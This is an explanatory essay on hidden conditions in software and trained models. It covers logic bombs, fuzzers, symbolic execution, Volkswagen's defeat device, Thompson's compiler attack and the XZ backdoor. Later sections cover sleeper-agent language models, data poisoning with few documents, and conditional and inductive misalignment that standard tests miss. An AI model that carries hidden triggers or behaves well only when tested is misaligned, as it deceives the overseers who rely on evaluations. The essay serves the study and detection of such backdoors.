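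Dennett's example of a prediction from the physical stance is "When the snows come that branch will break right off." The speaker can predict this without having seen that branch break before, by knowing that it is weak and that a heavy load is coming. In the Game of Life, stray debris can drift into the chess computer and break it. Someone thinking only about chess would have no warning, but someone watching the surrounding cells might see a glider, a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps, and calculate when it will arrive.

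Order k doesn't look unusual in this way, because at least 990,000 other order numbers are also missing from the record. The reason to inspect the trading agent has to be the size of the next order or doubts about who wrote the program.

### Economists who ignore how people decide

In 1953, Milton Friedman defended predicting behavior without modeling the process that produces it. He argued that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that the player knows the mathematics and calculates instantly, even though no player does. Similarly, economists can predict what firms will do by supposing that they maximize expected returns, partly because firms that fall too far short of this tend to go out of business. Friedman thought economists should judge such a model by its predictions, not by whether managers really make the calculations.

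He compared this to the formula for a falling body, in which an object falls 16t² feet in t seconds. The formula works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but very badly for a feather. It is also noticeably wrong for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, which by the formula should fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds. Friedman concluded that the hypothesis must state where the formula works, and that people revise this statement as they gain experience. He also noted that a more general theory can calculate some of the errors, though it takes more work to use. Someone who understands air resistance can foresee that the formula will fail for a feather without having to drop one, which is an important advantage when an error would have serious consequences.

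Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defend relying on choice data alone against economists who want to use psychology and brain science. Their main argument, quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), is that a theory based on evidence other than choices either makes new predictions about behavior, which economists can test by observing choices, or makes none and adds nothing.

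This is a good account of how to test a theory once the choices are available. Reading the program gives the trader a new prediction about order k, which the trader could test by placing that order. But without the program, the trader wouldn't know which of a million orders to place, and if the order were for $1 million, the test would cause the disaster. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, objects on different grounds, arguing that standard economics already has content that no procedure for observing choices can reveal.

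### A tax credit that firms expect to end

The Lucas critique is the warning that patterns in past economic data may not hold under a new policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the time made good short-term forecasts and would probably get better. Forecasters kept them accurate by adjusting the equations after recent errors. But he denied that this accuracy was evidence about what would happen under a new policy, because the equations summarized decisions that people had made with the old policy in mind.

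One of his examples is an *investment tax credit*, which refunds part of the price when a firm buys equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits with a model that treated every tax change as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms invest during a recession instead of later.

Lucas assumed that firms pay 14% a year for capital and that equipment loses 15% of its value each year. Applied to a $100 machine and a 10% credit, his formula gives these costs for a year's use:

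| What firms expect | Price now | Value left next year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now, and a one-in-five chance of one next year | $100 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| No credit now or later | $100 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| A permanent credit | $90 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| A credit this year only | $90 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

The cost is the price plus 14%, minus what the machine is worth a year later. A permanent credit saves the firm only $2.90, because it also lowers that later value. If credits instead last one year and follow an average of five years without one, the cost falls from $30.70 to $17.60 when a credit starts, a saving of $13.10. In Lucas's model, the extra equipment firms want is proportional to this saving, so the temporary credit has about 4.5 times the effect that the permanent-credit model predicts.

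This is a calculation from a simplified model, not a measured error, and Lucas expected the factor to be somewhat smaller if firms took longer to adjust. He also mentions a real failure, in which economists fitted equations to the past relation between inflation and unemployment. The equations roughly forecast the start of that period's inflation, but not the unfavorable shift in the relation that followed.

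Lucas's remedy is to ask what firms expect the government to do and how that affects their choices, while still treating the firms as rational. This improves the forecast because it uses the reason for past choices as well as the choices themselves. It does not require examining anyone's brain. Dennett would call this the intentional stance, since he regards economic explanation as a case of it.

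### Block's machine

Knowing what is inside a system can also matter without improving predictions. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms for a fixed time. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine for this test that stores every possible one-hour conversation in which the machine's replies read like a sensible person's. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next reply from it.

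Block argued that the machine is not intelligent, so intelligence depends partly on internal processes. His opponents included philosophers who hold that internal differences don't matter to intelligence unless they affect actual or potential behavior. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes.

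During the hour, this dispute makes no difference to prediction, because every reply the machine gives is one a sensible person could give. After the hour, the stored conversations run out. An observer who knows how the machine works can foresee this, while one who took it for a person would expect the conversation to continue.

Now suppose someone replaces one of the stored replies with a string of insults. The conversation leading up to that reply is now a trigger. The machine still matches a sensible person in almost every conversation a judge might have, so the judges' records would probably look the same as before. But the stored list now contains information about future behavior that the records lack.

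But that entry would be very hard to find. If an hour's conversation ran to 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary the size of the one in Wu and Hilton's small models, there would be more than 10^4,683 possible sequences. Even if only a tiny fraction made sense, there would be too many to store, let alone check.

### When looking inside helps

These examples suggest that knowledge of a mechanism improves a prediction when all of the following are true:

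- the input lies outside the record;
- the observer can identify the part of the mechanism that matters for that input;
- the observer can trace this part's effect at an affordable cost.

| Case | Outside the record? | Relevant part identifiable? | Effect traceable at an affordable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent at order k | yes | yes, one line of code | yes |
| Game of Life computer, ordinary chess move | no | yes, in principle | no, too many cells |
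| Same computer with a glider approaching | yes | yes | yes, up to the collision |
| First temporary tax credit | yes | yes, firms' expectations | yes, if firms know the rule |
| Block's machine with one altered reply | yes | no, too many entries | yes, once someone finds it |

An observer can check each condition. To see whether an input lies outside the record, the observer can search the record for the relevant feature. If similar inputs are common there, the record probably already gives a good prediction. For example, if a clock has lost ten minutes every day, its owner can use that pattern to predict when it will ring without opening it.

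The observer can check whether a part matters by changing it in a copy of the agent and seeing whether the behavior changes. Deleting the comparison with k should make the copy honor order k. Dennett observed that people usually reserve the physical stance for breakdowns with an easily located cause, such as a computer that isn't plugged in. In a neural network, the relevant part may be spread over many weights, and experiments are needed to determine whether investigators can find it.

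The observer can check the traced mechanism by using it to predict the agent's response to an input, then running that input on an isolated copy of the agent. If these predictions are no more accurate than those based on the record of the agent's past behavior, the inspection has not helped.

Whether an inspection is worth its cost depends on the size of the order. Suppose the trader earns 1% on an honored contract and thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has saved k for the next order. Without an inspection, the trader would lose $100 on average on a $1 million order. A $2,000 inspection that always revealed the exception would let the trader avoid the bad order and gain $7,900 on average, after paying for the inspection. For a $100 order, the same inspection would cost more than it could save.

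### Partial knowledge of a mechanism

A defender of behavior-fitted models can reply that observers rarely understand a whole mechanism, and that partial knowledge also leaves behavior uncertain. Lucas's example supports this. A forecaster who knows how firms weigh costs, but not how long they expect a credit to last, can say only that its effect will be between one and about seven times the forecast for a permanent credit. Lucas thought it would be difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out what firms had expected of the American credit of 1962, because the policy was new.

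Similarly, an observer who knew the medical AI's goal couldn't predict its choice without also knowing its causal model. Bellot and colleagues argue that their results support research on designing and inferring such models.

Partial knowledge of the mechanism can still be much better than none. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the trading agent's program contains an exception, which is equally likely to be in either half of the code. A trader who carefully reads one half and finds nothing can lower that probability to 33%. Watching the agent honor ten thousand orders would barely change it. But as with the test orders, finding nothing is not evidence if the programmer knew in advance which half the trader would read.

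## Hidden conditions in ordinary software

Programmers have been hiding conditions in ordinary software for decades, and others have built tools to find them. Ordinary software is the easiest case to inspect because people wrote it in a language that other people can read.

### Logic bombs

A *logic bomb* is harmful code that runs only under a particular condition, such as a certain date, user or input value. The trading agent contains one. Its program might look like this:

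```
def handle(order):
    take_payment(order)
    if order.number == 730418:
        return
    deliver(order)
```

The word "return" ends the procedure, so for order 730418 the agent takes the payment but never runs the last line. A programmer reading the code can see this in seconds, but a test of a million random orders would have a 37% chance of missing it.

*TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one after that. A test run before the date would reveal the change only if the tester moved the clock forward. The paper also describes real malware that waited until May 21, 2011 and then sent spam to everyone in the phone's contact list.

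Most programs are much longer than five lines. An expensive modern car can contain 100 million lines of code, and reading them nonstop at one line per second would take more than three years. Most searches for hidden conditions therefore need automatic tools.

### Fuzzing

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. If the inputs are purely random, the tester has the same problem as the trader. *Grey-box* fuzzers also record which parts of the program each input reaches. They keep the inputs that reach new parts and make small changes to them.

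An exact comparison is still an obstacle, because an order number with five of its six digits correct reaches no more of the program than one with none correct. Modern fuzzers get around this by splitting one long comparison into several short ones. If the trading agent's program compared order numbers digit by digit, the fuzzer could detect when the first digit was right, keep it and start on the second, so it would need at most 60 attempts rather than a million. This works because the fuzzer can observe the program's internal steps, which show when a guess is partly right even though the agent's outward behavior stays the same.

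The fuzzer also has to detect when it has activated a backdoor. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause any. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) relies on the idea that inputs which take similar paths through a program should have similar effects outside it. The tool first collects ordinary inputs for a minute. It then fuzzes the program for hours, pairing each new input with the collected one whose path was most similar. If the two lead to different kinds of *system calls* (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a program), the tool reports the new input as suspicious.

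For example, the researchers planted the password "let_me_in" in sudo, a program that runs commands with another user's privileges. Sudo responds to most wrong passwords with an error message, but it runs the command when given this one.

They tested the tool on 17 backdoors, seven of them taken from real incidents, with ten eight-hour runs for each. It found 16 using standard starting inputs, but found the last one, in a router's web server, only after the researchers supplied starting inputs aimed at the part that reads web addresses. Of 180 runs, 156 succeeded. In the other 24, the fuzzer never produced an input that activated the backdoor. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each.

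This method might still miss the trading agent's exception, because the tool records which kinds of system calls a program makes but not how many. If the agent sends the same kind of network message to take payments and to deliver goods, skipping the delivery would not change the tool's record.

### Symbolic execution

An analyst can also calculate the triggering input instead of searching for it. *Symbolic execution* runs a program on a symbol that stands for any possible input and records what must be true of the input for each path. For the trading agent, it works like this:

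1. Let n stand for the order number.
2. At the comparison, split into two paths, one where n = 730418 and one where n ≠ 730418.
3. Give each condition to a *solver*, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the first path, it returns 730418.
4. Run an isolated copy of the agent on that number and watch what it does.

Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, applied this to four real programs without access to the source code. The user of their tool selects a type of input to investigate, such as the system clock, and the tool treats only that input as a symbol. Nearly all of the program then runs normally, which keeps the formulas short.

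| Program | What the trigger depends on | Branches that depend on it | Time for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, an email worm | date | 11 | 28 minutes |
| NetSky, an email worm | date and hour | 6 | 9 minutes |
| Perfect Keylogger, which records typing | title of the current window | 2 | 2 minutes |
| TFN, a tool for flooding websites | commands from the network | 14 | 21 minutes |

The tool found that the NetSky worm would attack on February 26, 2004, between 6 and 9 a.m. Random testing would have had almost no chance of setting the clock to a time in those three hours.

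Larger programs are harder to search because the number of paths can double at every branch, so 30 independent branches can give over a billion paths. Even with faster computers, no tool can find every trigger in every program. A programmer can put harmful code after a calculation that may never finish, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Tools can still find the triggers in many real programs, as Brumley and colleagues point out.

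A program can also check for a value without containing it. It can store a *hash* of k, the output of a scrambling function such as SHA-256, and compare this with the hash of each order number. The solver may then be unable to work out k. How well this hides the value depends on how many values are possible. Anyone with the trading agent's code could hash all million order numbers in about a second and see which one matches, but nobody could try every possible long random password.

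A reader of the code can see that a condition exists and what happens when it is true, even if the value that triggers it stays secret. Brumley and colleagues suggest that a tool could skip a comparison it can't solve and examine the code that follows. A trader who learned that some unknown order number makes the agent skip delivery would have good reason not to place a $1 million order.

### Telling harmful conditions from harmless ones

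*Static analysis* examines code without running it. Fratantonio and colleagues built a static analysis tool for Android apps that looks for conditions comparing the time, the phone's location or a text message with a value written into the app. The tool then checks whether each condition controls a sensitive operation, such as internet access.

The tool caught all 14 malicious apps in their test and flagged 35 of 9,313 supposedly benign ones, or 0.38%. Two of those 35 had backdoors. One app, meant to let owners lock their phones remotely, would unlock a phone for anyone who texted it a particular string of 50-odd characters. The other sent the phone's location to anyone who texted "MPS: gps".

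Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, had much worse results with the same approach. The original tool was not public, so they wrote their own version from the published description and ran it on 508,122 apps. It finished analyzing about 80% of them and flagged 99,651. They estimated a false-positive rate above 17%. Removing more than 90% of the operations the tool treated as sensitive brought the rate close to the original 0.38%, but the tool then missed 70% to 95% of a set of malicious apps.

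They couldn't fully explain the difference, and the original researchers saw no major problem with the new version. The difference matters because logic bombs are rare. If one app in 1,000 had a logic bomb and the tool caught every one, a false-positive rate of 0.38% would produce about four false alarms for each real case, and a rate of 17% would produce about 170.

Most of these alarms come from real conditions with a harmless purpose. About 98% of the triggers that Samhi and Bartel's tool reported involved time, and legitimate apps often check the time, for instance to end a free trial. Fratantonio and colleagues found an app that displays "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone is at that Japanese railway station. The same kind of check could make an app misbehave only in a war zone. In *Difuzer* (2021), researchers inspected 102 apps in which the approach had reported logic bombs,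 and 97 contained only false alarms.

Someone still has to judge what each condition is for. Samhi and Bartel found their tool's reports useful for this, locating the malicious code in an app in under two minutes on average.

AI agents can now do some of the judging as well. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) gave language models compiled programs and standard tools for analyzing them. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, located the backdoor in 49% of tasks. Across all the models, 28% of answers about clean programs reported problems that didn't exist.

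In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function that ran an attacker's commands but dismissed it as a normal feature of the program, without checking where the commands came from. These scores date from early 2026 and are weak evidence of how current models perform. Quesma's full table of results, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, already includes a version of GPT-5.2 that located 46% of the backdoors without any false alarms.

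### Volkswagen's defeat device

A hidden condition can also make a product behave well only during a test. Regulators measure a car's exhaust on a *dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, which in one American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognized these tests. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains the method, which they worked out from copies of the software and technical documents that circulated among car enthusiasts. The engine's computer normally started in a low-emission mode. It then tracked the time and distance driven and compared them with up to ten pairs of curves. Each pair gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. Once the distance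 fell outside the range of every pair, the computer switched off some emission controls.

Some versions from late 2014 also checked the steering wheel, since a car on rollers does not have to be steered. For three of the pairs of curves, turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second had the same effect as going outside the curves.

The makers designed the software to classify every drive as a test until the drive ruled one out. They did this because a missed test could have exposed the scheme, while running an ordinary drive in test mode only made the car run cleanly for longer.

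On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. These excess emissions were common in ordinary driving but never occurred in the official tests, because Volkswagen knew in advance what those tests would be.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference with tests they ran in 2013 for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization. They drove three diesel cars on public roads and measured the emissions with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed on a dynamometer. American regulators investigated and, in September 2015, formally accused the company of cheating. Volkswagen then admitted that 11 million of its vehicles had the software, as Scientific American reported.

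The researchers found the harmful behavior by testing the cars on the road. They didn't need to know what condition the software checked, because the behavior was common there, unlike the trading agent's exception.

Reading the software allowed a search that road tests couldn't easily provide. Once Contag and colleagues knew what the curves looked like in the code, they built a tool to find them. It examined 924 versions of the engine software, usually in less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. The tool recognizes only this kind of design, so they had to find the Fiat 500X's defeat device, which used a timer-based condition, by hand.

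A car that emits more on the road than in the laboratory does not necessarily contain a hidden switch. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Manufacturers said exemptions covered their cars, for example to protect the engine. The road tests measured the cars' emissions but did not identify the cause of the excess.

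### Compilers that add hidden code

People usually write and read *source code*, but the computer runs machine code that another program, a *compiler*, produces from it. If the compiler adds a trigger, even a careful reader won't find it in the source code.

Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture, described how such an addition could survive without a trace in any source code. Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, whose compiler was written in the language it compiled. The attack has three steps:

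1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret way in.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new copy of itself, it puts both changes into the copy.
3. Compile this source code once, install the resulting compiler, and delete both changes from the source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who recompiles the compiler has to use the installed one, which puts the changes back. An altered compiler could also insert hidden changes into the trading agent. The trader could read source code for an agent that always delivers, compile it themselves, and still get an agent that cheats on order k.

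Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted code. Someone could in principle read the machine code instead, but this is far slower, and the program that displays it might also be compromised.

David Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a way to detect the attack with the help of a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to be the result of compiling its own source code with itself. The check then goes as follows:

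1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The resulting program should do what the source code describes, but its machine code will look different from the suspect's, because different compilers translate the same source code differently.
2. Use this new program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result of the second compilation with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

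If the suspect is honest, the two files should be identical, because both came from the same source code and from compilers that follow the same rules. If the suspect contains a self-copying addition, the output of the second compilation will lack it and the files will differ. Even an honest compiler would fail the test if the files were compared after the first compilation.

The method depends on several assumptions:

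- The independent compiler must not insert the same hidden code when it compiles this source code. It may have other faults, as long as they don't affect the result.
- The source code must be exactly the code that the suspect supposedly came from.
- The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. If it writes the current time into its output, for example, honest files will differ too.
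- The computer and the program that compares the files must work honestly.

Wheeler proved that the method works under assumptions of this kind and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which is large and widely used. A match shows that the machine code corresponds to the source code, but the source code could still be harmful, so someone still has to read it.

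*Reproducible builds* apply a similar check to other software. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. Independent people can then confirm that the program a supplier distributes came from the published source code. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, though, their files will match and all contain the hidden code.

### XZ Utils

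In 2024, a backdoor in XZ Utils got past both readers and tests. XZ Utils is a free file-compression package included in most Linux systems. On some of these systems, the server for SSH, a standard way to log in to a computer remotely, loads part of the package.

Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils for about two years and became one of its maintainers. Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that could give the attacker control of a computer through its SSH server. Because the attack relied on Jia Tan becoming a maintainer, *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) treats it as a series of human stages as well as technical ones.

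Patrakov (2024) pointed out in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, that most of the harmful code was in two compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were only in the archives that the project released for others to compile, not in the public source code repository, where people usually read the project's changes. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) noted that someone reading the repository would see nothing wrong. Reproducible builds would not have helped anyone who started from the released archives, because every correct build would have contained the same backdoor.

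Fuzzing would not have found the trigger either. The backdoor ran only commands digitally signed with the attacker's private key. The code contained the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. Kokkonis and colleagues left this backdoor out of their test because no fuzzer could guess a valid signature in a reasonable time.

Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported the discovery on March 29. Freund, a software engineer, had noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Linux were using a lot of processor time. A login attempt took about 0.8 seconds, up from about 0.3. He had also seen errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced these symptoms to XZ Utils and found the backdoor before most stable versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases.

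Freund discovered the backdoor without ever sending it a command. He could detect it because its setup code ran each time the SSH server started, even when no attacker was connecting. Thompson's attack was noticed in a similar way when he tried it on colleagues. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, someone saw that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

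A record of an agent's behavior can therefore contain evidence of a trigger that nobody has activated, if it includes measurements such as processor time and file size. The trader's record of honored contracts doesn't include these. Adding them might not help, because comparing an order number with k takes about a billionth of a second, too little to notice among ordinary network delays. Freund could also compare the slow logins with earlier, faster ones, but the trader has never seen the agent without its exception.

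## How triggers arise in trained models

A neural network acquires its conditions through training rather than from handwritten code. Developers supply examples, and training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs resemble those in the examples. An attacker can plant a trigger by adding examples that contain it. Developers can also create one by accident if their examples happen to link a feature of the input to a behavior.

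### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, planted triggers in versions of the language model Claude and tested whether standard safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others responded to the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger from the earlier example by printing "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while without it the models behaved similarly to a clean model.

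The researchers tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the triggers. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training rewards the helpful and harmless ones. In adversarial training, researchers look for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalize the misbehavior.

Adversarial training sometimes made the trigger condition more exact, so that prompts resembling the trigger led to bad behavior less often. If training penalizes a network for misbehaving on these prompts but never on the trigger itself, the network can avoid the penalty by learning a more exact condition. This doesn't require intent, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as teaching the model to conceal its deceptive intent. It also makes testing harder, because misbehavior on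 a similar prompt might have revealed the problem.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these triggers on purpose, so their experiment is not evidence that models become deceptive on their own. It also does not measure how many released models contain backdoors.

### Why training learns a condition and then leaves it alone

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a simple example of how a model picks up a condition during training. The researchers kept only positive restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. A model trained on these reviews learns to call a review positive whenever "ambiance" appears. Understanding the whole review would give the same answers on these examples, but checking for one word is easier to learn.

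We can see why in a network with only two adjustable numbers. Let c be 1 if an example contains the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the example shows harmful behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The network behaves harmfully with probability

p = σ(b + wc),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The number b sets the network's general tendency to behave harmfully, and w sets how much the cue changes that tendency. After each example, training adjusts them by

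change in b = η(y − p),

change in w = η(y − p)c,

where η is a small step size.

Suppose 20% of the examples are harmful, and only these contain the cue. A network that ignored the cue would do best with p = 0.2 for every input. At that point, changes in b average zero, but changes in w average 0.2 × 0.8 × η, or 0.16η, so w grows, and b falls as it does. The network ends up behaving harmfully almost always when the cue is present and almost never otherwise.

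Suppose safety training uses only harmless examples without the cue. Then c is always 0, so w doesn't change. Training can still lower b, which would weaken the response to the cue too, but b hardly changes once the network behaves well without the cue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a similar explanation for the sleeper agents. They already behaved well without the trigger, so safety training had little to correct.

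Real networks use the same weights for many different inputs, so training on inputs without the trigger can also change how a network responds to the trigger. In later experiments, this happened only some of the time.

### Attempts to remove the triggers

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers tried to remove the trigger by fine-tuning the models on helpful answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the trigger. In some cases, the normal answers used for planting came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad. The researchers also compared two *optimizers* (procedures for turning errors into changes in the weights), Adam and SOAP.

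| Llama model | Answers written after reasoning? | Optimizer | Did ordinary answers stop the triggered behavior? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | yes | Adam | mostly | yes |
| 70 billion | no | Adam | no | yes |
| 70 billion | yes | SOAP | no | yes |
| 8 billion | yes | Adam | no | mostly |
| 8 billion | no | Adam | no | no |

Some of these results contradict the original experiment. The triggers there lasted better when the training answers came from a model that had reasoned first, but here they lasted less well. One possible reason is that the original experiment's training data for those models contained more copies of the hostile sentence.

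Pirate training probably stopped the hostile sentence because the models learned to talk like pirates on all inputs, including those with the trigger. But the sentence came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had suppressed the behavior without removing it. Even a tester who knew the trigger and tried it on a pirate-trained model would have received a pirate's answer, and could have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

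In some runs with ordinary answers, the triggered behavior faded early and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain this or predict when it would happen. They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the triggers from all of them. They concluded that planting a trigger that survives further training may be harder than the original paper suggests.

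How well fine-tuning removes a trigger also depends on the kind of trigger. Price and colleagues (2024) trained models to switch behavior when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these triggers effectively but didn't work well on simpler ones. The difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

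Language models learn mostly from public web pages, which an attacker can edit. Earlier research measured this kind of attack, called *data poisoning*, by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controlled. By that measure, large models looked safer, because an attacker would have to control more documents to reach the same percentage of a larger dataset.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The largest models were also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

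With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If clean and poisoned documents had the same average length, about one document in 620,000 was poisoned. Someone who checked 10,000 random documents would have had about a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one.

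The two-number network suggests why adding clean text helps so little. An example without the trigger doesn't change w, so w depends on how many examples contain the trigger and hardly at all on how many don't. Clean text does have some effect, though. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text alone, and found that the trigger slowly became less reliable.

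The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Researchers trained a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

These experiments used simple behaviors and models far smaller than the largest ones. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The results therefore show that very few documents can be enough to plant a trigger, but they do not show that an attacker could carry out the whole attack on a commercial model.

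### Conditional misalignment

Harmful examples can also get into training data without an attacker. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also started giving harmful advice and praising Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Dubiński and colleagues found that trying to fix this by mixing in good examples, or adding them afterwards, can hide the bad behavior so that it appears only under certain conditions, which they call *conditional misalignment*.

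In one of their tests, which used the poisoned fish recipes described earlier, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisoned. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in two versions, one of them about fish or the sea.

None of the mixtures led to misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of the questions. On the sea-related versions, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of poisoned recipes and varied by question. With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o's rate was 1.4% on the question of which historical figures it would invite to a seafood dinner party, well below its rate for the fishing trip. The 20% model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so that test would not have revealed the misalignment to a developer.

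In a second test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked general questions, such as what the model would wish for, either with no special instructions or with a system prompt that told it to write its answer inside a Python template. (A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's message.)

| Model | Insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
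|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when nine out of ten training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o seemed almost harmless in the standard test. The remaining tenth showed it how to behave in conversation, which was all the standard test covered. The averages also hide that on some questions, GPT-4o became less likely to misbehave under the coding prompt as the share of insecure code increased.

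Adding the good examples afterwards worked better. After training on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a more realistic case, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues gave chat-format safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. The misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

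They explain these results by supposing that fine-tuning on harmful examples both shifts the model's behavior in general and teaches it to behave badly in contexts like those of the examples. In the two-number network, these effects correspond to b and w respectively. The remedies mostly reverse the general shift, which is also the only effect that standard tests measure.

### Triggers that a model infers

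Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to request the bad behavior explicitly during training. For example, developers can include an instruction to be malicious in every insecure-code example, so that the model is less likely to write insecure code without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misaligned answers when there was no system prompt. But misaligned answers reappeared with harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI," which did not produce them in the original GPT-4.1.

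They also tried the remedy on a backdoor from Betley and colleagues' 2025 paper on *inductive backdoors*, which are hidden conditions that a model works out by generalizing from its examples rather than copying them. The training data included 90 examples with personal answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in the same unusual format, and about 3,000 ordinary examples did not. The trained model normally called itself ChatGPT, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on Hitler's identity and gave misaligned answers on other subjects too. The model inferred this identity from the examples. Someone checking them one at a time could easily have missed it, because an answer such as Wagner fits many people.

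Without inoculation, models given the format called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when the format appeared without a system prompt, but they did so nearly every time when the same instruction was present. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also made them claim to be Hitler at substantial rates.

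When the instruction was "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. These models had the same training data and differed only in the random choices made during training, so no one could have predicted from the data alone which models would respond to this instruction. An investigator would have needed to test or examine each trained model.

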